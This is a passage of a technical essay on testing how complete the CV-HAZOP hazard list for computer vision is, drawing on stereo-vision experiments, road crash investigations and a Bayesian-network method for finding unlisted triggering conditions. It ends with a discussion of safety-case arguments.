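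Simulation makes some hazards easier to study, but it also biases which hazards researchers choose. According to *UnrealStereo*, researchers had made few attempts to measure the effect of individual hazards because marking the affected areas in images was difficult. Its tool marks them automatically. Researchers with such a tool will probably concentrate on hazards it can render well, such as shiny surfaces, and have less reason to study a worn lens mount.

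This bias can hide a gap completely, because comparing the list with the literature cannot reveal a hazard missing from both. To expose such a gap, the reviewer needs a second sample from people who did not have to produce images, for example camera makers' repair manuals and instructions for installation and cleaning. If the list covered 90 per cent of the causes in research papers but 60 per cent of those in manuals, the higher figure would reflect researchers' habits more than the list's completeness.

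### Entries that match almost anything

Even with a strict rule, broad entries can collect false matches. "Object has unexpected texture" could match an adversarial patch, a dirty sign, a patterned coat and a lorry with a landscape painted on its side. The reviewer can check for this by counting how often the mappers used each entry. Suppose they matched 102 of 120 causes, or 85 per cent, but 36 of those matches went to the same three entries. Without those entries, coverage would be 66 of 120, or 55 per cent. The reviewer should then check each of the 36 matches, since some may be sound.

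It is also possible to estimate how often mappers find a match where none exists. The reviewer chooses 20 hazards that are on the list, deletes every row that describes them from the mappers' copy, and mixes these hazards in with the causes from the literature. Any match that the mappers find for one of the 20 must be false. Let *f* be the share of the 20 that they match anyway, *m* the share of the literature's causes that they match, and *c* the share that is really on the list. If the mappers recognise every true match, and match the missing causes at the same rate as the deleted hazards, then

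*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

and so

*c* = (*m* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If the mappers match 85 per cent of the causes in the literature and 10 of the 20 deleted hazards, the corrected coverage is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 70 per cent.

The most direct test applies the matching rule literally. The reviewer gives the matched entries, without the causes, to a test engineer who has not seen the literature sample and asks for three tests per entry. If the engineer's tests reproduce only 60 of the 102 matched causes, coverage for testing purposes is 60 / 120, or 50 per cent. This takes longer than the other two checks, so a reviewer may prefer to use a random sample of the matches.

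Reference sets can contain over-general items too. Adee and colleagues use "weather" as a single factor, which CV-HAZOP's entries for fog, hail, snowflakes and raindrops easily match. But a match for fog alone would then count as covering all weather, including kinds that the list may lack. The reviewer should split such items into specific conditions before mapping starts, and leave out any that the source describes in too little detail to split.

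## Checking the list against observed failures

Failures of working systems are a harder test of the list than the hazards in research papers and catalogues, because they include some that nobody had thought to study.

A reviewer can check the list against observed failures in two ways. One is to have experts mark the places in images where a listed hazard occurs, then test whether algorithms make more errors there. The other is to collect failures, establish their causes, and look for each cause on the list. Only the second can reveal a missing hazard, because the first covers only hazards already on the list.

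### Do listed hazards cause errors?

Zendel and colleagues made the first kind of comparison for stereo vision, in which software estimates distances by matching points between two camera images. Experts searched three public datasets for listed hazards and outlined the areas where they found them. KITTI shows road scenes, while Middlebury 2006 and Middlebury 2014 show indoor scenes. The team then ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm misplaced its match by more than two pixels or found no match.

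The team compared error rates in four kinds of area, which it called masks.

| Mask | Pixels it includes |
|---|---|
| Shape | The outlined hazard |
| Box | A rectangle centred on the same place |
| Random | Rectangles of the same size, in 100 random positions in the same image |
| All | The whole image except for a strip at the left border |

Error rates were highest in the outlined shapes and slightly lower in the boxes around them. The random rectangles had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the marked areas and the choice of images don't explain the higher rates in the shapes and boxes.

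To rule out chance, the team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each pair of stereo images, the test takes the difference in error rate between two masks. It ranks these differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks with the signs restored. If the two masks are equally difficult, the positive and negative ranks should roughly cancel out. With *n* differences and a signed sum *W*, the test statistic is

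*z* = *W* / √(*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1) / 6)

Suppose there are ten image pairs, and the hazard area has the higher error rate in all of them. Then *W* is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and *z* is 55 / 19.6 = 2.8. This is above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

When the results of all six algorithms were pooled, the hazard areas were significantly harder than both the random rectangles and the whole images. The results for one algorithm, SCAA, showed the same trend but were never significant on their own. The differences were generally smaller for newer and more complex algorithms, so an entry that describes a serious difficulty for one algorithm may matter much less for its successor.

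These results are averages over many marked areas, so they don't show that every entry describes a real difficulty. If three-quarters of the marked hazards doubled the error rate and the rest had no effect, the average would still be clearly higher. The six algorithms were also hand-designed, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about trained networks.

Later work partly fills these gaps. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) reports a second experiment, with nine stereo algorithms and five groups of datasets, in which images containing hazards tended to be the difficult ones. It also describes WildDash, a set of road images that the team chose with the list in mind. Developers can use WildDash to calculate how much each hazard reduces the performance of software that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. A reviewer could use such results to find list entries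 that have no effect on a particular system.

The KITTI results were erratic because many pixels had no reference distance to compare with. The dataset's reference distances come from a laser scanner, which also performs poorly on reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. A comparison can therefore miss some of the worst failures, because the scanner fails in the same places.

Even a much higher error rate in the marked areas does not show how many errors have causes outside the list. Suppose the marked areas cover 10 per cent of the pixels and have an error rate of 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. For every 100 pixels in the image, there are then 4 wrong pixels inside the marked areas and 9 outside, so 69 per cent of all errors lie outside.

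Those errors could reveal missing hazards. In the stereo experiment, however, the experts only had to mark each hazard once per dataset, so an error outside the marks could come from another example of a listed hazard. A reviewer would have to mark every occurrence of each listed hazard before using such data to test completeness.

### What accident reports showed about HAZOP

The best-known test in the other direction comes from process plants. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish plants and added 18 from the FACTS accident databank. They evaluated HAZOP and three other methods: action error analysis, which looks at operators' mistakes; failure mode and effects analysis; and the management oversight and risk tree, which also covers organisational failings.

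Overall validity, the share of actual contributors that the methods would have identified, was 0.55. It was 0.66 for the physical parts of the plant, 0.49 for human actions, and 0.33 for management and information. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state.

The overall figure depends on the mix of contributors. If half the contributors were physical, 30 per cent human and 20 per cent related to management and information, these rates would give 54 per cent. With a mix of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, they would give 61 per cent. Similarly, a camera hazard list would score higher if it were checked only against lamps, fog and lenses than if it were checked against everything that contributed to a crash.

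Suokas and Pyy also expected the methods to cover management and information factors more often in general terms than in the specific form they took in an incident. CV-HAZOP's entry for a model that misses essential situations is also too general.

The figure of 55 per cent is lower than the 71 per cent that Caseley and colleagues quote for HAZOP from Suokas's earlier trials, even though judges who know what happened are usually too generous. This suggests that the choice of plants, methods and accidents matters at least as much as hindsight. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the validity of CV-HAZOP lies between 55 and 71 per cent.

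### Five failures on the road

Zendel and colleagues do not report a validity figure for CV-HAZOP, so a reviewer has to start from individual failures. The table shows five of them, judged by the strict matching rule from the literature comparison.

| Failure | Closest CV-HAZOP entry | Would it have prompted a test? |
|---|---|---|
| An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | An object has a completely different shape from the one expected | Probably not |
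| A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light | A light source is in an unexpected position | Probably not |
| Teslas crash in sun glare, fog or dust | A light source is too strong; the medium is optically thicker than expected | Yes for glare and fog, less certainly for dust |
| Teslas drive through red lights | Depends on the cause | Unknown |
| Tesla robotaxis allegedly speed in school zones | Depends on the cause | Unknown |

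In Tempe, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software kept changing its classification of her, which is the malfunction behind Molloy and McDermid's guide word "intermittent". According to US accident investigators, the software restarted its prediction of her path after each change. CV-HAZOP has no location for the software that plans the car's path, so it can't represent what happens when that software receives a series of contradictory results.

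The car, which had radar and lidar as well as cameras, detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. The scene was dark, but that doesn't explain why the software failed to recognise her. A hasty reviewer could still match the crash to the entry for a scene that is too dim, and so wrongly count it as a failure the list covers.

The moon case is different because the image may have lost no information. The list gives a lower detection rate as the consequence of a light source in an unexpected position, but the Tesla detected a traffic light that did not exist. An engineer who followed the entry would probably move a lamp and check whether the software still recognised the objects around it.

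The crashes in glare, fog and dust are the clearest match to the list. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating four such crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. One crash killed a pedestrian. FSD relies on cameras alone because Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021.

By March 2026, the number of crashes under investigation had risen to nine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering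 analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

CV-HAZOP's list includes glare and fog, so an engineer who used it would have had good reason to test for both. But the defect NHTSA alleges is that the system fails to detect when its vision is degraded and warn the driver properly. The list has no entry for a late warning, because CV-HAZOP's model ends with the algorithm's result and includes neither the driver nor the alert.

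NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, gives more examples of such contributors. It mentions a 2024 update that changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks about a Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. CV-HAZOP can describe how fog affects a camera, but not whether another sensor would have compensated.

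The reviewer's choice of scope can therefore change the list's score for the same crash. Suppose a crash has four contributors: glare, a system that does not detect its own degradation, a late alert, and a driver who doesn't realise that the cameras can no longer see the road. CV-HAZOP contains only the first, so its validity for this crash is 25 per cent. If the reviewer counts only visual contributors, its validity is 100 per cent. Both figures are legitimate if the reviewer states the scope, but only the lower one measures how much of the crash the list would have helped to anticipate.

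Even an entry that exactly matches an observed failure may not lead to an adequate remedy. Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. A developer can know about glare and still not deal with it well enough, so a crash in glare doesn't prove that the developer's hazard list was incomplete.

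The two remaining failures can't yet be matched to entries because their causes are unknown. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD broke traffic laws. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) mentions 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light, and some owners complained that FSD did not recognise signals correctly.

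If the software failed to detect a signal, the cause might be low sun behind the signal, a branch in front of it, or an LED lamp whose flicker made it look dark in some images. CV-HAZOP has entries for strong light, partly hidden objects and flickering light, so each of these causes could match an entry. But the software might instead have recognised the red light and driven on because of a planning error, which would be outside the list's scope.

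The allegation about school zones is even less specific. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition supported by three links to video footage, and at the time of opening the agency had not decided whether to grant it. The cause could be a worn sign, which is a visual hazard, or an outdated map, which is not. Until investigators establish the cause, a reviewer should record both cases as unscored instead of choosing the explanation that suits the list.

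These five failures illustrate the procedure, but we can't use them to estimate what percentage of failures the list covers, because they aren't a random sample. The nine crashes under investigation aren't one either. NHTSA selected them for reduced visibility, so they were almost certain to match a list that includes glare and fog. They also share a few conditions, so they represent far fewer than nine separate causes. Even if nine independent, random failures all matched the list, up to 28 per cent of failures could still have unlisted causes, at 95 per cent confidence.

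The investigation's scope also affects which crashes are included. In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. A crash in ordinary rain might therefore not appear among the nine. To score the list fairly, a reviewer needs failures collected regardless of cause, such as every crash of one system over two years.

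### Searching recorded errors for new conditions

Crashes are rare, but a perception system makes many smaller errors that developers can record. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) used such errors to look for conditions that experts had not listed. Their data came from lidar, mostly on European motorways, but the method would also work with camera images.

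They began with a diagram from the previous paper by Adee and colleagues, in which two experts had drawn the conditions they expected to matter. The diagram is a Bayesian network, which links causes to effects with arrows and gives each effect a table of probabilities. Here the effect is that the detector misses an object, and the three direct causes are another object hiding it, part of it lying outside the field of view, and reflections. Weather, road conditions and illumination affect detection through reflections.

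The probabilities come from counts in the recordings. If the detector missed 60 of 200 objects recorded under the same combination of conditions, the table gives a miss probability of 0.3 for those conditions. Adee and colleagues used 80 per cent of the data to fill in the tables and kept the rest for testing.

For each object in the test data, they looked up the probability of the actual outcome, then calculated how often equally or less probable outcomes had occurred in the first part of the data. They counted an outcome as surprising if it was in the rarest 5 per cent, and sent a scene to the experts if more than 5 per cent of its objects had surprising outcomes.

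Suppose a miss of a fully visible car is among the rarest 3 per cent of outcomes. In a scene with 20 cars, one such miss is exactly 5 per cent of the cars and does not trigger a review, but two misses do. The experts then search the scene for something the diagram leaves out.

This selected about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In the test for missed objects, the experts looked at 62 scenes and found a possible new condition in 33. They suggested ten explanations, including dense traffic, vehicle dimensions, roadworks and cars loaded on a trailer. One of the ten, label errors, is a fault in the data rather than the scene.

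Adee and colleagues then added some of these conditions to the network and counted the surprising scenes again. If a condition helps explain the errors, adding it should reduce the number of surprising scenes.

| Condition added | Effect tested | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Hidden objects | −49.5% | Accepted |
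| Traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads. The team could not test several other suggestions, including cars on a trailer, because the data had no labels for them. A car on a trailer is similar to traffic lights carried on a lorry, since both are familiar objects in unexpected places. Engineers can now add such a case to a test plan, even without statistical confirmation of its effect.

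To use this method on CV-HAZOP, a reviewer would label a large set of images with the listed hazards and use the network to predict the detector's errors from those labels. Experts would then examine the scenes with more errors than predicted. Any new condition they found would be a candidate for the list, and the reviewer could check whether an existing entry was specific enough to have prompted a test for it.

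Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot show that a list is complete. They call an argument for completeness a challenge and concede that the network might still be missing conditions after several rounds of improvement. Dense traffic might also be a proxy for a third factor that nobody has identified. The 29 scenes that the experts couldn't explain may have contained an unknown condition that they didn't recognise.

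Some problems may not stand out. If a detector misses the same share of grey cars in every scene, the misses become part of the normal error rate in the tables, and no scene looks unusual. Adee and colleagues assume that rare kinds of scene appear in the test data but not in the data used to fill in the tables. They acknowledge that this may be false, since the two parts of a dataset are often very similar.

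### Missing reports and unknown causes

A reviewer who relies on reported failures will miss those that are unreported or not yet reported. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla did not submit its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, seven months later.

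Public records may include a crash without giving its cause. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly active, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. An outside reviewer may therefore know how many failures occurred but lack the information to match them to entries on the hazard list.

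Failures whose causes are never identified can make a list look better than it is, because investigators find familiar causes more easily. Suppose a system has had 100 failures, 60 from listed hazards and 40 from unlisted ones. Investigators recognise the cause in 80 per cent of the first group, since they know to look for glare and fog, but in only 30 per cent of the second. They therefore attribute 48 failures to listed causes and 12 to unlisted ones. The apparent validity is 48 / 60, or 80 per cent, although the true figure is 60 per cent.

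The reviewer can't correct this without knowing the two recognition rates, but can report the range of possible results. In the example, 40 failures have no known cause. Validity is 48 per cent if none of those causes is on the list and 88 per cent if all of them are. A safety case that quotes the 80 per cent should also state how many failures the calculation leaves out.

Crash data may contain few examples of a hazard that attentive drivers usually notice, because drivers often take over before anything happens. The same hazard could be much more dangerous in a vehicle without a driver. Records of driver interventions, repairs and perception errors would add some of the failures that did not end in a crash, although each source misses others. For example, a driver will not intervene when the system misses a pedestrian who was never in the car's path.

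### Reducing the effect of hindsight

Someone who knows that a failure happened can easily read it into a broad entry, so one person should read the investigation reports and another should search the list for matches. The first writes a short description of each cause, without the outcome, and mixes in equally plausible invented causes so that the second cannot tell which ones are real. The invented causes do not count toward the score.

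Blinding works poorly for famous accidents. Most perception engineers will recognise the Tempe crash from the phrase "a person pushing a bicycle", so a reviewer should rely mainly on less familiar failures.

A stronger remedy is to write the tests before the failures happen. The reviewer archives a dated copy of the list with the matching rule, the scope, and the source that will supply the failures. A test engineer then uses the archived list to write a complete test plan for the system. After a year or two, the reviewer collects the new failures and checks how many of their causes the plan included.

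Suppose the reviewer collects 40 causes of observed failures. A mapper who knows about the failures finds matching list entries for 32 (80 per cent), but the test plan includes only 24 (60 per cent). The 60 per cent figure better measures what the list helped the engineer anticipate. With only 40 causes, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 45 to 74 per cent.

The result also depends on the size of the plan, because an engineer with a budget for 1,000 tests will anticipate more failures than one with a budget for 50, even with the same list. A second engineer could write a plan of the same size without the list, to show how much of the 60 per cent comes from general experience.

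The team can still update the list after freezing a copy for a test. It can score each failure against the copy frozen before that failure happened and add the new causes to a working copy, which it then freezes for the following year.

The reviewer should then score repeated and new causes separately. Suppose the list contained 30 of the 50 causes found in the first year, or 60 per cent, and the team adds the other 20. The next year also produces 50 causes, and the updated list contains 40 of them, or 80 per cent. If 25 of these 50 are repeats from the first year, the updated list contains all 25 because the team added any that were missing. It contains only 15 of the 25 new causes, which is 60 per cent again. The engineers now know more about the failures their system tends to repeat, but the list is no better at anticipating new ones.

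## What is lost when the list is narrowed to one system

Most of the checks so far concern the generic list, but a project rarely tests against all 947 entries. Engineers delete the entries that seem irrelevant to their system and reword the rest to fit its task and operating domain. The safety case depends on this specialised list, and even good evidence about the generic list can't show whether the engineers removed too much.

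Suppose 200 visual hazards can affect a system and the generic list contains 180 of them, or 90 per cent. If the engineers wrongly delete 18 of the 180, the specialised list contains 162, or 81 per cent of the 200. Its coverage is the generic list's coverage multiplied by the share of relevant entries the engineers keep (0.9 × 0.9). It can't exceed 90 per cent unless they add hazards missing from the generic list.

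### Two reductions for stereo vision

The CV-HAZOP team reduced the list for stereo vision twice, in two papers that Zendel reprints. The first reduction was for the experiment that compared error rates inside and outside hazardous image areas, and the second was for a survey of the hazards in public stereo datasets.

| | Error-rate experiment | Dataset survey |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Greyscale pairs from perfectly synchronised cameras | Pairs, with no stated limit to greyscale |
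| Setting | Indoor rooms and roads, including snow, fog and rain | Indoor scenes and driving |
| Entries at the start | 947 | About 750 |
| Judged irrelevant | 552 | About 400 |
| Impossible to determine | 106 | None reported |
| Judged relevant | 289 | About 350 |
| Final list | 289 | 117 |

The final lists differ greatly in length, but similar numbers of entries were judged relevant. The survey's 350 entries fall between the 289 that the six experts in the experiment judged relevant and the 395 if the undetermined entries are included. The survey had fewer entries to judge because the team had already excluded most hazards involving time. If the team started from the same 947 entries, that exclusion removed about 200.

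Most of the difference between 289 and 117 therefore comes from how the team reduced the 350 entries. It discarded some as too extreme, and many others because rewording had turned them into duplicates. Together these steps removed 233 entries, but the team doesn't report how many each one removed. If 220 were duplicates, the list lost 13 hazards, but if only 150 were, it lost 83. It is also unclear what counted as too extreme, since the final list still includes a camera placed between two parallel mirrors.

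Comparing entry numbers provides a partial check. The paper on the experiment gives the numbers of 23 entries that the experts found in stereo images, and 16 of these are among the survey's 117. Three of the other seven look like duplicates. Entry 584, for example, describes objects of the same kind in a regular pattern, and the survey kept entry 555, about identical objects at regular intervals. The paper describes the remaining four only as causing overexposure or underexposure, so a reader can't tell whether the team merged or dropped them.

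It is also unclear how many people decided each deletion. If the six experts in the experiment divided the 947 entries equally, each judged about 158, and most entries had only one reviewer. If all six read every entry, the 552 deletions deserve more confidence.

The 117 entries consist of 19 on light sources, 10 on the medium, 54 on objects and 34 on the camera. None comes from the algorithm location, probably because the team wanted entries that an analyst could find in a test image, and a fault in the software's model of the world isn't visible there. This makes sense for comparing datasets, but a project that adopted the 117 entries as its hazard list would have no algorithm hazards on it.

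The survey's operating domain is similarly limited because it was chosen with the available datasets in mind, whereas a safety case has to start from where the product will operate.

### Different readings of the same entry

Analysts could read the same generic entry differently, so the team wrote one agreed description for each entry in the survey, stating as precisely as possible what a test image should show. The team also found that such a list needs revision after analysts first use it, to clear up misunderstandings and remove more duplicates.

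For the error-rate experiment, the team reworded only about 20 per cent of the 289 entries and considered the rest specific enough. The later complaint about ambiguity suggests that some of those were not. An expert who misreads an entry may delete it as irrelevant, and nobody will then notice the misreading during annotation.

Agreeing on one reading can itself remove a hazard. Generic entry 790 is about cameras that are too close together, which makes distance estimates less accurate. The approximate error is

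Distance error ≈ *Z*² × *e* / (*f* × *B*)

where *Z* is the distance to the object, *e* the matching error in pixels, *f* the focal length in pixels and *B* the spacing between the cameras. For an object 20 metres away, a matching error of half a pixel, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a spacing of 50 centimetres, the error is 0.4 metres. If a narrower housing halves the spacing, the error doubles to 0.8 metres.

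The survey's version of entry 790 instead specifies identical left and right images of a varied scene. Software should then find no displacement anywhere, as if everything were infinitely far away. A system could recognise this input as faulty and still misjudge distances in the narrower housing.

Rewording can also improve an entry. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, the row for no light sources lists sensor noise as a possible cause of wrong input. The stereo version adds a test of whether the system detects that its output is untrustworthy.

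To keep the benefits of rewording without losing other readings, engineers should store the generic text and entry number beside the new wording. If two readings describe different hazards, each should have its own row. The team's instructions for the experiment already allowed analysts to add a row when an entry was too generic.

Even with the revised wording, the analysts did not settle every case. Of the 117 hazards, they found 48 in the datasets and reported 50 as missing from all of them. The other 19 are presumably those they set aside because the reference data were missing, the affected area was too small or the experts disagreed.

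### Merging hazards into groups

The team merged entries further for WildDash, its set of colour road images. It sorted the relevant hazards into ten groups, partly because it had too few images to test each hazard separately. It also couldn't always identify a cause from its effect, since a blurred image may result from motion or poor focus.

Such merging can hide differences in performance, as it did in the group called "particles", which combined fog and heavy rain with slight snowfall. The team found that performance varied widely within this group and planned to split it. The combined scores could suggest that particles hardly matter, since a trained model scored 30.2 on images without particles and 29.3 on images with severe ones, where 100 would mean perfect agreement with the correct labels.

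Another group contained images in which the car's own bonnet was visible. The model's score fell from 32.9 on images with no visible bonnet to 22.4 on those where it was most prominent. The images may have differed in other ways, so the bonnet may not explain the whole drop. None of the 117 stereo entries mentions the bonnet, so engineers who reused the stereo list for this model would have had no prompt to test for it.

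### Recording the reason for every deletion

Entry 2 of the generic list describes a scene with so many light sources that it has too few shadows, which can cause errors in algorithms that use them. It isn't among the survey's 117 entries. The team may have considered it irrelevant because stereo matching doesn't need shadows, or merged it with entry 140, a bright scene with almost no shadows. Engineers working on a detector that does use shadows would have to restore the entry unless the team merged it, in which case the hazard is still on the list. The published list doesn't include reasons for deletions, so they would have to work out again whether entry 140 covers the hazard.

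A project can avoid the problem by recording a reason and a condition for reopening each entry.

| Reason | What to record | When to reopen the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | The stated limit and what enforces it | The limit changes or the system crosses it |
| The algorithm does not use the property | The property and the software version | Engineers replace or retrain the algorithm |
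| The hardware prevents it | The component and its specification | The camera, lens or supplier changes |
| Duplicate | The number of the entry that covers it | Someone rewords or deletes that entry |
| Too extreme | The threshold and the evidence for it | The condition occurs, or its expected harm increases |

Snow may be irrelevant to a warehouse robot, but only if the robot never enters the loading yard. The record of the deletion should cite that limit and explain what keeps the robot indoors. If the robot passes a test for a hazard, the entry should stay on the list with the result beside it, because a later version of the software may fail the same test.

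Entries that nobody can judge yet should also stay on the list. The six experts put 106 entries in this category because they couldn't settle them from the existing test data and needed more background knowledge. Engineers on a real product may be able to get that knowledge from the camera supplier. Until they do, each entry should state what information is missing and who is responsible for finding it.

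A second reader should judge a random sample of the deleted entries, mixed with retained ones, without seeing the first reader's decisions. Suppose this reader checks 100 of the 552 deletions and finds two that the system's scope does not justify. The estimated error rate is then 2 per cent, or 11 wrong deletions in total, with an upper bound of 6.2 per cent, or 34, at 95 per cent confidence. Dropping the 106 undetermined entries would lose 53 relevant ones if half of them applied, so resolving the undetermined entries may deserve more effort than rechecking the deletions.

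If the readers disagree, the entry should stay as long as one of them can describe how the hazard might affect the system. The original team applied a similar rule to cells.

The generic list can change too, since Zendel and colleagues planned to moderate additions from the community. A project should keep a dated copy of the version it narrowed. If a later version has 50 new entries, nobody on the project has yet judged whether they apply.

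A change of camera, algorithm or operating domain calls for a new review, starting with the entries whose recorded reasons no longer hold. If the reasons are missing, the engineers have to go back to the full generic list. Reading all 947 entries at two minutes each takes about 32 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a safety-critical product. The CV-HAZOP team suggests using earlier evaluations of comparable tasks as templates to save time, but if a template doesn't include the reasons for its deletions, engineers may repeat deletions that are wrong for the new system.

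### When colour starts to matter

An engineer working on greyscale stereo matching could reasonably delete an entry for a light source of an unexpected colour, such as a yellowish street lamp that emits very little blue. The survey's 117 entries include none on the spectrum of a light source, but the team doesn't explain why.

Suppose a blue road sign reflects 10 per cent of red light, 20 per cent of green and 60 per cent of blue, and its white border reflects 80 per cent of each. The lamp emits red at full strength, green at 70 per cent and blue at 5 per cent. A common conversion to greyscale adds 30 per cent of the red value, 59 per cent of the green and 11 per cent of the blue.

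| | Under white light | Under the yellowish lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: red, green, blue | 10, 20, 60 | 10, 14, 3 |
| Sign in greyscale | 21.4 | 11.6 |
| Border in greyscale | 80 | 57.5 |

Both surfaces become darker under the lamp, but the border is still much brighter than the sign, and the ratio between them rises from 3.7 to 5.0. If both cameras respond to colour in the same way, they record the same change, and the software can still match the edge of the sign between the two images. The deletion is therefore sound if there is enough light to keep noise low.

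Now the company replaces the stereo software with a trained detector that uses colour to recognise signs. Blue was the sign's strongest colour under white light, but it is the weakest under the lamp. If the training images showed signs mostly in daylight, the detector may miss this one or put it in the wrong class. The hazard is now relevant, even though the lamp, sign and cameras have not changed.

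If the original team marked the deleted entry only as "not applicable", the new team may copy the deletion. It would be more useful to record that the software matches greyscale images from two cameras with the same colour response, and that the entry must be reopened if either condition changes. The switch to a colour detector would then put the entry back on the list.

The reopened entry also needs its own test. None of WildDash's ten groups covers the colour of light, and a street under yellowish lamps would probably be classed as underexposed. An engineer should instead photograph the same signs under white and yellowish lamps, adjusting the exposure so that the images are equally bright. If the detector fails only under the yellowish lamps, darkness can't be the explanation.

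## What safety claims the evidence can support

A safety case can make four claims about a specialised hazard list. The table ranks them from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team followed the method | A full worksheet with notes on empty cells, the analysts' qualifications and the reason for every deletion | The model may lack a parameter |
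| The list matches or exceeds what comparable analyses find | Raw lists from independent teams, other catalogues, and a matching rule that the reviewer chose in advance | All the analyses may have the same gaps |
| Few relevant hazards are missing | The same evidence, plus failures from after the team froze the list | Hazards that are hard to find may be missing from every source |
| The risk from unlisted hazards is below a stated level | A count of dangerous failures over a known amount of representative operation | Future operation may differ |

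The published record of CV-HAZOP supports only part of the first claim because its public worksheet has gaps. Without further evidence, a developer can say little more than that the test plan draws on CV-HAZOP.

A list with few missing hazards doesn't guarantee low risk, because the system could meet one of the missing hazards every day. A system with a poor list may still be safe because it moves at walking pace and stops for anything in its way.

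### An argument that few hazards are missing

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for a British defence laboratory. In their template for hazard analysis, the result counts as complete and valid if suitably qualified people follow appropriate methods. They concede that it is "hard to demonstrate completeness" and ask for evidence that the analysts used all reasonable means to achieve it.

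For an imaginary driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a town, such an argument might run as follows:

1. The model has a location and a parameter for every way in which the shuttle's vision can go wrong.
2. Qualified analysts properly considered every cell.
3. The engineers deleted only entries that cannot affect the shuttle on its route.
4. Two independent teams, a sample of research papers and three years of repair records revealed few relevant hazards that the list lacked, and the engineers added those.
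5. The hazards in these sources are a fair sample of all relevant hazards.
6. Neither the shuttle nor its surroundings have changed in a way that matters.

Therefore, few relevant hazards are missing from the list.

The model is likely to have gaps where two analyses meet. Suppose the brake engineers' study ends at the tyres and the vision engineers' study begins at the light source. Hard braking tips the camera down, so it loses sight of the far end of a crossing, and each team assumes the other has dealt with this. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, recommends covering every such boundary twice. The analysts ask how braking affects the cameras and how camera errors affect braking, once while reviewing the brakes and again while reviewing the cameras. This doesn't help with a cause that belongs to neither study, such as a mistake by the company that labels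 the training images.

The worksheet can show that analysts visited every cell, but not how well they thought about each one. Turner breaks a guide-word study into 25 steps and notes that a team may repeat some of them hundreds or thousands of times. If an analyst has a 2 per cent chance of a lapse in each of 884 cells, the expected number of cells with a lapse is about 18, and the chance of completing the study without one is about one in 57 million. With a second analyst, the expected number of cells in which both have a lapse falls to 0.35. This assumes that their lapses are independent, which may not be true if both find the same cells tedious.

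Even a deletion with a recorded reason can be wrong. Engineers might delete snow from the list because the operator has promised not to run the shuttle in it. But if snow starts mid-route, the shuttle has to recognise it and stop, perhaps using the same cameras that the snow is covering. Snow therefore belongs in the test plan even if the shuttle never sets off in it.

Repair records are also incomplete, because they contain only faults that someone noticed and took to a workshop. They will include a cracked lens that a mechanic replaced, but are unlikely to show that a shuttle once mistook a poster for a pedestrian, since it wouldn't be sent for repair over that.

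The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the sample is fair. Two teams mostly agree on the hazards that are easy to find, and analysts can stop finding new hazards because they think alike. Siddique argues that whether an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm "cannot be verified prior to deployment". The engineers can't fully resolve this doubt, but they can narrow their conclusion to a claim that an assessor can check, namely that the list is missing few of the hazards that these teams, papers and records could reveal.

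Adee and colleagues point out that new phenomena may emerge on the road even if the first set of triggering conditions was sufficient. For example, a shop on the shuttle's route might install a bright video screen that shows life-size people. The safety case should name someone who travels the route regularly and has the authority to reopen the list.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If the doubts are not independent, the chance could be as high as 90 per cent, when the premises always fail together, or as low as 40 per cent, when no two premises ever fail together.

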